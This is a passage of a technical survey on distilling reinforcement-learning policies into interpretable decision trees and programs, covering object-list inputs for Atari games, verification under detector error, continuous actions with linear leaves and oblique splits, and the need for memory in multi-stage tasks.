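The object features also lost some information, since the best fit in Flappy Bird, 0.096, came from a pixel tree with 1,144 leaves. The study shows that pixel trees are large, but it did not measure how well any of the trees would play. It does offer some evidence that object features are easier to understand. After a short introduction, all 12 people in a survey could say what the object features meant, while only 4 could describe what the pixel tree had captured.

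Linear leaves do not make pixel trees much simpler. Linear model U-trees, which Guiliang Liu and others proposed in 2018, predict action values with a linear formula in each leaf. In the 2021 comparison, one such tree needed only 157 leaves for Flappy Bird. But each leaf's formula had a weight for every input. That made about 7.7 million weights in total, so the leaf count is a poor measure of the tree's complexity.

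In work they described as preliminary, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network that plays the Mario AI benchmark into a soft tree, whose tests are learned filters over the input instead of yes-or-no questions. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021), a later study on the same benchmark, the controller receives a 10 by 10 grid of cells centred on Mario, and the emulator labels each cell with the object it contains. Testing a single cell is useful here because the label identifies the object and the grid gives its position relative to Mario. For example, one test can mean "there is a red coin directly above Mario".

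### Turning the picture into a list

The usual solution is to place a detector between the image and the tree. A complete controller of this kind works as follows:

1. The camera or game produces a frame.
2. The detector finds the objects in it and reports the type, position and perhaps size of each.
3. A tracker matches these objects with those in the previous frame, so that the controller can compute their speeds.
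4. The controller writes the results into a list of fixed length, with an agreed value for objects that are absent.
5. The tree reads the list and selects an action.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. If two enemies swap places in the list between frames, their computed speeds are meaningless, even if the detector has located both perfectly.

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides two hand-built ways to obtain the list of objects for Atari games. One filters the picture by colour and by where each object can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, so the filter uses screen position to distinguish them. The other method reads the objects' positions from the emulator's memory instead of the picture. It is about 50 times faster on average and can follow objects that blink or pass behind others.

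Learned detectors were much less reliable in their comparison, which used the F1 score. This score combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that are reported. Averaged over seven games, the neural detectors SPACE and SPOC scored 31.5% and 77.3%, and the memory method scored 93.9%. In Tennis, SPACE and SPOC scored 3.6% and 40.2%. These figures date from 2023, and newer detectors may well do better, but Atari objects remain difficult to detect because many are only a few pixels in size. The memory method lost points whenever it correctly reported a ghost that was invisible in that frame, because Delfosse and colleagues scored it against the colour filter.

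An object list can also omit something the task requires. The memory of Ms. Pac-Man does not store the maze walls as objects, so OCAtari does not report them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a trade-off between extracting too much, which adds noise, and extracting too little, which discards details the controller needs. Its method, OCCAM, blacks out every pixel that does not belong to an object and passes the remaining image to a convolutional network. Giving that image to a tree would remove the moving background, but each test would still check only one pixel.

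### INTERPRETER: small trees over Atari objects

Given a suitable list of object coordinates, small trees can play several Atari games well. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled networks for eight games with a method called INTERPRETER. It runs the DAgger loop for ten rounds of 10,000 steps and converts the best tree into a Python program. Its main change is to give CART the difference between every pair of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves, so the tree can test the player's height minus the ball's height in a single split.

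The number of differences grows with the square of the number of coordinates. Seaquest, a submarine game, has 172 coordinates, so it has 14,706 differences. INTERPRETER first removes coordinates that never change, which leaves 54 in Seaquest and reduces the differences to 1,431. Without this step, the computer ran out of memory in the games with the most objects.

Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the network in six of the eight games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough to beat it. When Kohler and colleagues removed the differences and kept only axis-aligned splits, no tree came close to the networks, even with many nodes. An object list was therefore not enough without a way to compare objects with each other.

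VIPER's weighting made no difference in these experiments. Trees of the same size played Atari Pong about equally well with and without it, which contradicts the large reductions in tree size that Bastani and colleagues reported for that game. Kohler and colleagues suggest several reasons, including their use of oblique splits and a teacher whose action values had to be estimated from its action probabilities. The advantage of weighting probably depends more on such details than the 2018 results suggest.

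Tennis was the clearest failure, since no program with up to 64 nodes matched the network. Kohler and colleagues then trained two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and joined them with a test for which side the player was on. The combined program outperformed the single 64-node program with almost the same number of nodes. At least part of the failure was therefore in CART's search, which had missed a better tree that its own kind of splits could express.

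Named objects also let people correct a policy by hand. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the rewards come mainly from shooting enemies, so neither the network nor its copy rescued divers often. Adding one rule at the top of the program, to go up when a diver's coordinate is above zero, raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, the program used the opponent's height in one of its tests because the opponent follows the ball almost perfectly. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's preserved the score and made the program work against an opponent that stands still after each return.

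Tests on familiar, named objects can still make little sense. The Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's height and compares the result with 1.24. CART selected this test because it separated the recorded actions, and the test has no other obvious meaning.

To save computation, Kohler and colleagues gave the trees object lists from the emulator's memory, so the INTERPRETER results don't test object detection. They mention several systems that do start from the image, including INSIGHT (Luo et al., 2024). INSIGHT adapts an image-segmentation network to find the objects, trains a neural policy on them, and distills that policy into polynomial equations. Its Pong equations combine coordinates from the last four frames and contain dozens of terms, and Kohler and colleagues do not consider them interpretable.

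### Features that work but have no names

A newer approach uses values computed inside the teacher network as the tree's inputs. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained networks that compress four Atari frames into 16 numbers before choosing an action. They recorded 1,000 episodes from each network and fitted a tree to predict the chosen actions from the 16 numbers. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees almost exactly matched the returns of two teachers. In RoadRunner, they reached 98.9% and 102.7% of their teachers' returns. In both games, a third teacher played a single action throughout, so its tree was a single leaf and the result is uninformative.

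These trees did better than the LunarLander trees, which took eight physical quantities such as speed and angle as inputs and kept between 46% and 82% of their teachers' returns. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the 16 numbers come from late in the teacher's computation, after much of the processing needed to choose an action.

The result is hard to interpret. One path in the Ms. Pac-Man tree tests F13 > 0.81, F7 ≤ 1.97 and F11 ≤ 20.08, then selects action 7. The network chose that action in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that reach this leaf, but nothing explains what F13 measures. Qian and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. They also drew the trees only to a depth of three but evaluated the full trees, whose size they do not give.

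Other researchers are trying to automate the choice of meaningful inputs. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models that connect images with text to replace hand-designed features. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees showed that good features matter even without images.

### Finding out which part loses the return

When a tree with a detector plays worse than the original network, the detector, the list or the tree may be responsible. An engineer with access to a simulator can separate them by measuring the return of four controllers:

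1. the original network, which reads pixels;
2. a network trained on the true object list from the simulator;
3. the tree on the same true list;
4. the tree on the detector's output.

If the network that receives the object list plays much worse than the one that receives pixels, this suggests that the list omits something important, provided that the list network had enough training. Any further drop when a tree replaces that network comes from using a tree, and any drop when the tree receives detected objects instead of the true ones comes from detection errors. Delfosse and colleagues compared the two kinds of network in eight Atari games. Networks that received only the positions of moving objects in the last two frames played at least about as well as networks that received pixels, so a short list contains enough information for those games, at least.

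### What a proof about the tree covers

A proof about a tree that reads an object list leaves out part of the controller. Let z be the list and T the tree. The verifier computes reachable sets of lists,

S_{i+1} = {f(z, T(z)) : z ∈ S_i},

where the model f predicts the next list from the current one and the action. In operation, however, the tree receives d(g(s)), where s is the true state of the system, g(s) is the picture of it, and d is the detector. The proof therefore establishes a conditional statement. *If* the detector reports the correct list at every step, and *if* f correctly predicts how the listed quantities change, then the system stays safe for n steps from every starting state in S₀. It does not cover objects that the detector misses, objects that it reports in the wrong place, or quantities that are not on the list.

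One reply is that this omission does no harm. Nobody writes equations of motion for pixels, so any model used in a safety proof has to use positions and speeds. A safety proof for a network that reads pixels would need the same model plus a mathematical description of how each state looks to the camera.

The reply is correct about the model, but it treats the true positions and the reported positions as the same thing. The physics depends on where the ball is, while the tree's action depends on where the detector reports it to be, and the proof uses z for both.

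For example, suppose a paddle moves along the bottom of the screen by up to 1 pixel per step and catches the ball if their centres are at most 4 pixels apart. The ball falls straight down, slowly enough for the paddle to reach it from anywhere. The tree moves the paddle towards the ball's reported position and stops it directly underneath. If the reported positions are correct, it is easy to prove that the paddle catches every ball. If the detector always reports the ball 5 pixels too far to the right, the paddle stops 5 pixels from the true position and misses every ball, except perhaps near the right-hand wall. Delfosse and colleagues counted an object as correctly detected if its reported centre was within 5 pixels of the true one, so this detector could have a perfect F1 score.

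The engineer can repair the proof by including the error in it:

S_{i+1} = {f(z, T(z + e)) : z ∈ S_i, |e| ≤ δ}.

Here z is the true list, e is the detector's error, and δ is the largest error allowed. The verifier must now check every action the tree might take for any error up to δ, so it considers both branches whenever a value is close to a threshold. This makes the proof harder, but it also gives a precise limit on the detector's error. In the paddle example, the proof succeeds if δ is at most 4 pixels and fails at 5.

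Missed objects do not fit this scheme, since a missing ball is not a small error in its position. The rule that Kohler and colleagues added to the Seaquest program appears to rely on a coordinate of zero meaning that there is no diver. If so, the program cannot distinguish a missed diver from an absent one. A detector that misses the ball independently in 1% of frames will miss it at least once in about 87% of 200-step episodes. If any miss could be fatal, an engineer who bounds the risk per episode by adding up the risk at each step needs a miss rate of at most 0.005% to guarantee a risk of at most 1%. To support that miss rate with 95% confidence, the detector would have to process about 60,000 independent test frames without a miss. Consecutive frames from one episode look alike and are not independent, so the test would need many more frames than that. The result would also apply only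 to the conditions in which the engineer collected the frames.

Omitting a quantity from the list is more dangerous when the model omits it too. In Seaquest the submarine has a limited supply of oxygen, and Kohler and colleagues point out that the tree cannot learn to respond to the oxygen level if the list omits it. If the model f also omits it, a verifier may prove that the submarine survives, but the proof holds only for a game in which it never runs out of air. The model should therefore include everything that affects safety, whether or not the tree receives it. If the model includes oxygen but the tree's input does not, the proof fails unless the tree's other rules happen to bring the submarine up in time.

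The reply about symbolic models does not help ReShap's Atari trees. Their inputs are numbers such as F13, and no known equations describe how F13 changes when Ms. Pac-Man moves. To prove anything about the trees' behavior over time, a verifier would have to include the convolutional network and the way the game draws its screen, which is the problem distillation was meant to avoid.

The source of the images determines how much of the remaining gap an engineer can close. A simple video game draws the same screen every time for a given state. On an 84 by 84 screen with one ball and two paddles that move vertically, there are only about 50 million combinations of positions, so a computer could check a single-frame detector on all of them. The images from a road camera can't be checked exhaustively, because lighting, dirt and unfamiliar objects can change them in countless ways. In that case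 the engineer can prove that the tree tolerates detector errors up to δ, but can only estimate how often the errors exceed δ. If the machine can measure the quantity directly, for example with an angle sensor on a joint, it is better to give the tree that measurement. The proof then needs a bound on the sensor's error, which is much easier to establish than a bound on an image detector's error.

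## Smooth actions: approximating a continuous controller with steps

Even a tree with perfect measurements can fail, because it may be unable to output the right action. Many machines need a continuous action, such as a motor torque or a steering angle, which a neural network can vary smoothly as the state changes. A tree with one fixed action in each leaf can't do this. If it has 16 leaves, it can output at most 16 different actions, and as the state changes, its action stays constant and then jumps.

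CART grows such a tree almost as before. Each leaf outputs the average of the teacher's actions over the examples that reach it, and CART picks the split that leaves the smallest squared error instead of the lowest Gini impurity.

### How many steps a slope needs

Suppose the state has d variables, each between 0 and 1, and the teacher's action is their average. The tree must stay within 0.05 of the teacher in every state. A short argument gives the number of leaves:

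1. Within a leaf the tree's action is constant, so the teacher's action can vary by at most 0.1 there.
2. A leaf is a box with sides l₁, …, l_d. The average of the variables is lowest at one corner of the box and highest at the opposite corner, and the difference is (l₁ + … + l_d)/d. The average side length is therefore at most 0.1.
3. Of all boxes with the same average side length, the cube has the largest volume. Each leaf's volume is therefore at most 0.1^d.
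4. The leaves have to fill the unit cube, whose volume is 1, so the tree needs at least 10^d of them.

A regular grid of cubes with sides of 0.1 reaches this minimum. The grid has 10,000 leaves with four variables, as on cart-pole, and 10¹⁷ with 17, as on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Doubling the precision multiplies the number of leaves by 2^d.

A single linear leaf represents the same teacher exactly, with a weight of 1/d on each variable and no tests. Oblique splits help almost as much, even with fixed actions. Nine parallel cuts, at averages of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, make ten leaves for any number of variables. The enormous grid therefore reflects a limit on what axis-aligned trees with fixed actions can represent compactly.

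Linear leaves lose part of their advantage when the teacher's action is curved. Suppose the action is the average of the squares of the d variables. Fixed leaves still need 10^d boxes. A straight line stays within about 0.03 of x² on each half of the interval from 0 to 1, so it is enough to halve every variable's range and put a linear leaf in each of the 2^d resulting boxes. This takes 16 leaves for four variables and 131,072 for 17.

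The number of leaves a single tree needs can grow exponentially with the number of motors, whatever splits it uses. Suppose each of m motors follows the average of its own separate group of variables. Each leaf fixes the actions of all the motors at once, so the tree needs at least 10^m leaves. With six motors, as on HalfCheetah, that is a million. A separate oblique tree for each motor needs only ten leaves, or 60 in total, but proving something about the whole controller may still require checking a million combinations of leaves.

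### Why trained trees are much smaller

The formula covers every state in the cube, but a working controller visits very few of them. The variables of a moving robot tend to change together. Suppose that in every state the robot reaches, all the variables lie within 0.01 of a common value, which varies between 0 and 1 from state to state. Any one variable then predicts the average to within 0.02. A tree that tests only that variable needs 17 leaves, whether the state has 4 variables or 400.

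The choice of training states can matter as much as the tree. In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) trained oblique trees on states from three sources: the teacher network's episodes, random points in a box around those episodes, and a loop much like DAgger. On Acrobot, a tree with a single test solved the task when trained on states from the episodes or the loop, but no tree of up to ten levels solved it when trained on the random points. On Mountain Car, random points also led to larger trees, partly because the trees copied odd actions that the network chose in areas its episodes never entered.

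The teacher's own episodes can also cover too narrow a range of states. On LunarLander, trees trained only on those episodes failed at every depth up to ten, while trees with two levels succeeded when trained on either of the other sources. A small tree of this kind works only while the system stays near the states in its training examples.

Some tasks also tolerate coarse actions. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, the engine force can take any value between −1 and 1. A tree with one test and two fixed forces scored 94.2, slightly more than its teacher's 93.5.

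### A constant action cannot hold an unstable state

Coarse actions cause more trouble when a controller has to balance something. Let x be the distance from the target, such as the angle of a pole, and suppose that one control step changes it to

x' = 1.2x + u,

where u is the action. With no action, the distance grows by 20% per step. A smooth controller with u = −0.7x gives x' = 0.5x, so the distance halves at every step and the force fades away with it.

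A leaf with a fixed action c cannot do this. Two states in the same leaf both receive c, so the difference between them grows by 20%. The state can rest only at x = −5c, and any disturbance from that point grows until the state leaves the leaf.

The simplest balancing tree has two leaves and applies a force of −0.1 when x is above zero and +0.1 otherwise. From x = 0.05, the state moves to −0.040, 0.052, −0.038, 0.055, −0.034 and so on. It stays between −0.1 and 0.1 but never settles, and the force reverses at almost every step. Engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*, and they call a sustained, repeating oscillation a *limit cycle*. Halving the force narrows the band to ±0.05, but the weaker force can only bring the state back from distances below 0.25, instead of 0.5.

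A tree can switch less often by doing nothing near the target. Suppose it applies no force while x is between −0.1 and 0.1, and a force of 0.07 towards zero when x is between 0.1 and 0.2 away from zero. Starting at 0.05, x drifts out through 0.060, 0.072 and 0.086 to 0.104, and the tree pushes it back to 0.054. After that, x stays between 0.05 and 0.12, on the same side of the target, which is called a *steady-state error*. Stepan, Milton and Insperger (2017), in *Quantization improves stabilization of dynamical systems with delayed feedback*, analysed controllers that round their input in this way and found that the width of the final band is proportional to the size of the rounding step.

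A more sophisticated rule for choosing the forces would not solve the problem. Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, showed that no control strategy can make every trajectory of an unstable linear system converge to zero when the controller receives only rounded measurements of the state. If the system is not too unstable, some strategies can bring it arbitrarily close to zero for a long time. An ordinary linear controller that uses the rounded values produces chaotic motion. Much the same limit applies to a tree with fixed actions, because its output depends only on which leaf the state falls in.

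A controller can get around this result by changing how it rounds while the system runs. *Quantized feedback stabilization of linear systems* shows that this can achieve convergence even when the number of levels is fixed. An ordinary tree can't do this because its thresholds never change and it has no memory to store the current scale.

An engineer who accepts a small final band still needs to know how many leaves the tree must have. Fagnani and Zampieri's *Stabilizing quantized feedback with minimal information flow* gives formulas for systems of the form x' = ax + u. The table applies two of them to a = 1.2, for a state that may start anywhere between −1 and 1.

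| Final band | Leaves with equal steps | Leaves with steps that shrink towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 12 | 8 |
| ±0.01 | 120 | 14 |
| ±0.001 | 1,200 | 18 |

Equal steps bring the state into the band in one control step. Shrinking steps take up to ten control steps to reach the narrowest band, because each control step at least halves the distance, but they need far fewer leaves. CART makes leaves smaller where examples are dense, which may be near the target, but its squared-error criterion is not designed to produce this pattern.

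Steps can occasionally work better than a smooth action. If a controller overreacts with u = −2.3x, the next state is x' = −1.1x and the oscillation grows without limit. A version that rounds x towards zero in steps of h keeps the state within 1.2h of the target if it starts close enough, according to the formulas of Stepan and colleagues. This is unlikely to help much in distillation, since few engineers would choose a teacher that diverges.

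In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour looked for chattering and steady-state error on Inverted Pendulum, a version of cart-pole in which the force can take any value between −3 and 3. Their tree, at most seven levels deep, kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes. They proposed measuring the largest angle the pole reaches after the start of the episode and how often the force changes direction. The network kept the pole almost vertical with a gently varying force, while the tree reversed the force rapidly and the pole swung between two angles, one on each side of vertical.

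Al-Tamari and Kadour give no usable size for either effect. They report no switching rate, and they put the two angles at about ±0.5 radians, although an episode ends when the pole passes ±0.209. They also describe the result as a mathematical proof that the motion stays bounded, but 50 successful episodes are only evidence for this.

Return does not measure the chattering, because every step with the pole up earns a reward of 1 however often the force reverses. On real hardware, these reversals could wear out the motor and gears. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a low-pass filter. This would reduce the switching but also delay the force and add a quantity that a verifier has to track.

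### Evidence from simulated robots

Three studies report how well fixed-action trees control simulated robots that run, walk, hop or swim. Bastani and colleagues distilled a HalfCheetah network into a tree with 9,757 nodes, of which 4,879 are leaves. Ringer and Tokic (*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*) allowed at most 1,024 leaves on each of ten tasks. Cichocki (*Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, 2025) used DAgger and varied the number of leaves.

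| Study | Task | Leaves | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Ringer and Tokic | HalfCheetah | up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Walker2d | up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Swimmer | up to 1,024 | 355 | 355 |
| Cichocki | Hopper | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3,766 |

The two HalfCheetah trees differ in more than their number of leaves, so comparing them doesn't establish that 1,000 leaves are too few and 5,000 are enough. The smaller tree earned the higher return, 5,023 against 4,014, and looks worse only because its teacher was more than twice as good. The studies also used different algorithms to train the teachers and different procedures to distill them. A faster gait may need more precise actions, which would make the better teacher harder to copy. Neither study changed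 one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the number of leaves. Ringer and Tokic say only that the leaf limit is "probably" the reason. Distilling their HalfCheetah network again with 5,000 leaves would test this directly.

Cichocki's results on Hopper, a one-legged robot, come closer to such a test because the teacher stayed the same. Trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored less than 1,000, while a tree with 1,000 leaves scored about 3,000, still well short of the network.

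The number of state variables does not explain the pattern by itself. Swimmer has eight and Inverted Pendulum has four, yet 12 leaves were enough to match the network on both. Falling may partly explain it, since Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, and a swimmer cannot fall. But the tree also did poorly on HalfCheetah, where episodes do not end early.

Some of the shortfall may come from the search. Cichocki shows two Inverted Pendulum trees with similar structures from the same DAgger run. One balanced the pole for all 10,000 steps of a longer test, while the other, from a few rounds later, lasted 597. Cichocki's explanation is that the good tree never let the pole come close to falling, so the examples collected with it contained hardly any near-falls, and the later tree learned too little about handling them. Its failures supplied the missing examples, and the trees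 after it recovered.

Pruning also suggests that trees use their leaves inefficiently. Ringer and Tokic removed rarely visited nodes from a tree for the continuous version of LunarLander and measured the return after each cut. The full tree, with 1,024 leaves, averaged 236.5. The average fell to 163.5 at 126 leaves but rose back to 206.4 at 32. Returns varied by around 100 points or more between episodes, so the ranking of these tree sizes is uncertain. Even so, the tree kept most of its return after losing 97% of its leaves.

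### Linear leaves and a proof of stability

Linear leaves solve the balancing problem because a leaf covering states near zero can apply the smooth rule u = −0.7x. The state then settles without chattering.

Bastani and colleagues used this property to prove that a cart-pole tree is *stable*, meaning that the system converges to the target from every state in some region around it. Neither their original network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, because a full return only requires that the pole doesn't fall. They therefore copied a different teacher, an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes actions from a model of the physics. The resulting tree had three nodes (one axis-aligned test and two linear leaves) and also earned the full return of 200.

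The proof works as follows:

1. Take the leaf that contains the target state. Inside it, the whole policy is one linear function.
2. Look for a Lyapunov function V(s), which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. It plays the role of an energy that drains away. In the one-variable example V = x² works, since it falls to a quarter of its value at each step.
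3. Find the largest value ρ such that V decreases at every state other than the target where V(s) ≤ ρ.
4. Check that this region lies inside the leaf, because the calculation does not cover the other leaf's formula.

The main calculation took 3.9 seconds and proved stability at least for all states in which each of the four variables is within 0.03 of zero. A method that checks the state space piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume. The proof relies on a polynomial approximation of the physics, and the guaranteed region of ±0.03 includes only 13% of the standard task's starting states. A tree with fixed actions that chooses a new action only once per control step could not pass this test for any region, however small.

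Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much linear leaves add to performance. They trained trees with fixed leaves and trees with linear leaves by the same reinforcement learning method, instead of copying a network. All the splits were axis-aligned. The table gives the average return, with the numbers of leaves and parameters in brackets.

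| Task | Fixed leaves | Linear leaves | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 984 (32; 125) | 1,000 (2; 13) | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 192 (32; 157) | 301 (8; 165) | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 374 (16; 61) | 477 (16; 253) | 478 |
| Ring road, one lane | 120.5 (16; 61) | 120.7 (16; 765) | 121.7 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,272 (16; 77) | 1,249 (16; 2,189) | 1,012 |
| Figure-eight road | 1,004 (16; 61) | 994 (16; 509) | 1,104 |

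Lunar Lander gives the fairest comparison because the two trees have almost the same number of parameters. Linear leaves raised the return from 192 to 301, matching a network with more than 68,000 parameters. In the last three tasks, which use one car to smooth traffic, linear leaves needed many more parameters and brought no clear gain. Fixed actions seem to be precise enough there. On the figure-eight road, a 16-leaf tree copied from the network with DAgger earned 1,114, slightly more than the network.

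These results also suggest that poor search can make fixed leaves look worse than they are. On Inverted Pendulum, Paleja and colleagues' 32-leaf trees, distilled with DAgger, averaged only 777 out of 1,000, while Cichocki found a 12-leaf tree that matched its teacher. The figures are not directly comparable, because Cichocki reported the best tree and Paleja and colleagues averaged five runs. But Cichocki's tree shows that the low average was not due to a limit on what fixed-leaf trees can represent.

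The main drawback of linear leaves is that they are harder to read. In Lunar Lander each leaf needs two formulas, one for the main engine and one for the side engines, and each formula can contain all eight state variables. Paleja and colleagues therefore also trained trees whose formulas could use only a few variables. With eight leaves, two or three variables per formula kept most of the benefit: the return was 190 with one variable, 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight.

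*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a longer study of the same kind of tree, acknowledges that harder tasks may need larger trees even with linear leaves, and that a continuous output, such as a steering angle, may mean little to an end user without further explanation. Linear leaves also raise a safety concern, because a linear formula can output an extreme action in an unfamiliar state, while a fixed leaf can only output an action similar to those in its examples. The engineer therefore has to limit the output, and the proof has to include that limit.

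### Oblique splits

Oblique splits improve the boundaries between leaves, and linear leaves improve the actions inside them. On cart-pole, the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is slanted, because a pole that leans left but swings quickly to the right needs no push to the left. An axis-aligned tree approximates this boundary with a staircase, which an engineer can often recognise as a long run of tests that alternate between the same two variables.

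An engineer who knows which combination matters can add it to the tree as an extra input, like the coordinate differences in the Atari trees. Al-Tamari and Kadour did this with what they call pole urgency, the angle plus a constant times the angular velocity.

Engelhardt and colleagues used an algorithm to find the combinations. They used the same DAgger-like loop for both kinds of split and recorded how many levels of tests a tree needed to solve each task. Each leaf had a fixed action.

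| Task | Levels with axis-aligned splits | Levels with oblique splits |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 7 | 5 |
| LunarLander | more than 10 | 2 |
| CartPole with swing-up | more than 10 | 7 |

The LunarLander result is the most striking, since two levels contain only three tests. Oblique splits also helped on Pendulum, the only task in the table with a continuous action, but by less. This makes sense because they don't smooth the action inside a leaf. The other two tasks in the study, Acrobot and the continuous Mountain Car, needed only one level with either kind of split.

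The one-test CartPole tree resembles the three-line program from Verma and colleagues. That program's reported result of 183 steps out of 200 calls for some caution, because it averaged only 47 when Engelhardt and colleagues re-implemented it. They also could not reproduce the Mountain Car result, but the Acrobot program performed about as well as reported.

Oblique splits are harder to find than axis-aligned ones. For n examples with d variables, CART considers fewer than n × d axis-aligned splits at a node. The number of possible oblique splits grows roughly as n^d, so algorithms can only try a small selection. Engelhardt and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from random boundaries, and its results varied so much that they grew ten trees each time and kept the best.

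They are also harder to read. The whole CartPole tree consists of one test:

4.904x − 0.183v + 19.150θ + 1.520ω ≤ −0.0003,

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The sum mixes distances, speeds and angles, so it has no direct physical meaning. To find out which parts matter, Engelhardt and colleagues varied each weight and measured the return. The angle mattered most, and the cart's velocity could be dropped without any loss. Simply looking for the largest weight would have given the same answer here, but for many other tests it would have been misleading.

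Slanted tests also make verification harder because they cut a reachable set along a slanted face, which a box-shaped enclosure cannot represent exactly.

### Combining the two

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combined oblique splits with linear leaves and tested the result on nine control tasks, up to HalfCheetah. To choose a split, the algorithm draws many random boundaries through the recorded states. It fits a linear formula to the teacher's actions on each side of every boundary and keeps the boundary with the smallest total error. If that error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the boundary. The algorithm then removes variables that contribute little and merges neighbouring leaves that can share a formula. On Mountain Car, this left two rules, which performed as well as the network.

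Across the nine tasks, ORCAID's models earned about as much return as ordinary CART trees or more, and the CART trees sometimes fell below 75% of the network's return. ORCAID's models were also much smaller, except on HalfCheetah, where the CART tree performed far worse. Cubist, an older method that uses axis-aligned conditions and linear formulas, came close to ORCAID's return on most tasks, but its models were consistently larger. On HalfCheetah its return was slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the linear formulas account for most of the gain in return and the oblique splits for most of the reduction in size.

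Cubist and ORCAID take longer to train than an ordinary tree. On HalfCheetah, the tree took about 15 seconds, Cubist 22 minutes and ORCAID 30 minutes, including the time to run each model in the simulator. This is acceptable for most purposes, but HalfCheetah was the largest task in the study, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect that larger tasks may require reducing the number of state variables first.

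A closer fit to the teacher's actions did not always bring a higher return. On Inverted Double Pendulum, where one pole stands on top of another, small errors in the force have large effects, so the returns of the Cubist models varied widely.

It is less certain that people find these models easier to understand. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate the explanations, and ORCAID's rules were rated higher than those of CART and Cubist on most tasks. They left a survey of human readers to future work.

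## Long tasks: memory, loops and hierarchies of skills

An ordinary tree is *memoryless*, meaning that it always gives the same action for the same observation. In a task with several stages, the right action may depend on history that the observation does not show, such as which subgoal is complete, how many times the controller has repeated an action, or which of two activities it is in the middle of. Oblique splits and linear leaves help a tree choose a better action for the state it observes, but they do not add memory.

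### A key, a door and one bit of memory

Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 2. Cell 0 contains a key, which the robot picks up automatically, and cell 4 has a locked door, which opens if the robot arrives with the key. The robot observes only its cell number. The best route is two steps left and then four steps right.

No memoryless tree can follow this route, even with more nodes, more examples or a better search. It would have to choose left in cells 1 and 2 to fetch the key, then right in the same two cells to reach the door. If it chooses right in either cell, the robot never reaches the key, and if it chooses left in both, the robot never gets past cell 1 again. The best tree agrees with four of the teacher's six decisions, a fidelity of 67%, but its return is zero.

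One variable is enough to solve the problem:

```
at the start: has_key = no
at every step:
    if cell = 0 then has_key = yes
    if has_key = yes then go right else go left
```

So are two loops:

```
while cell > 0: go left
while cell < 4: go right
```

The second program has no variable, but the computer tracks which line it has reached, and this serves as its memory. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) describes such policies, whose internal state is the line where the program pauses and later resumes.

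A third solution is to give the ordinary tree the robot's last action as an extra input. The robot goes right in cell 0. In any other cell it repeats its last action, or goes left if it has not yet acted. This works because the robot's direction of travel shows whether it has the key.

Knowing the last action is not always enough. If a door opens only after three presses of a button, and nothing visible changes between presses, the controller needs a counter or a loop that repeats the press three times. Deciding when to switch tasks can also require memory. A cleaning robot might go to its charger when the battery falls to 20% and leave at 90%. At 50%, the right action depends on whether the robot is charging or cleaning. A memoryless tree with a single threshold at 20% would leave the charger at 21% and turn back almost immediately.

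A teacher that chooses its actions at random can hide the problem. In the corridor, a policy that flips a fair coin in cells 1, 2 and 3 and turns round at each end opens the door after 28 steps on average, but a tree that copies the policy's most probable actions may never open it.

If the teacher is an ordinary network with the same inputs as the tree, it has no memory either, so the tree needs none to copy it. The difficulty arises when the teacher is recurrent, meaning that it carries information from one step to the next, or when it receives inputs that the tree lacks. An engineer can test for this as follows:

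1. Search the records for nearly identical observations in which the teacher chose different actions.
2. Add the last action, a counter or a flag for each subgoal to the inputs, and fit the tree again.
3. Compare the returns of the old and new trees, and not only their fidelity.

The third step guards against a tree that only repeats its last action. If the teacher repeats its previous action in 95% of steps, such a tree has 95% fidelity on the teacher's records but never switches to a new action. The DAgger loop exposes this failure, but a recurrent teacher can label a state only after processing the student's whole episode up to that point, because its output depends on the history.

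### Languages with memory

*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* distinguishes stateless programs, such as decision trees, from programs with internal state, which can be harder to learn. The languages used to write programmatic policies differ mainly in what they can store.

| Language | What it stores from step to step | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| If-else only | Nothing | Choosing an action from the current state |
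| If-else with PID controllers | The last few sensor readings | Holding a car's speed |
| State machine | The current mode | Leaving a parking space |
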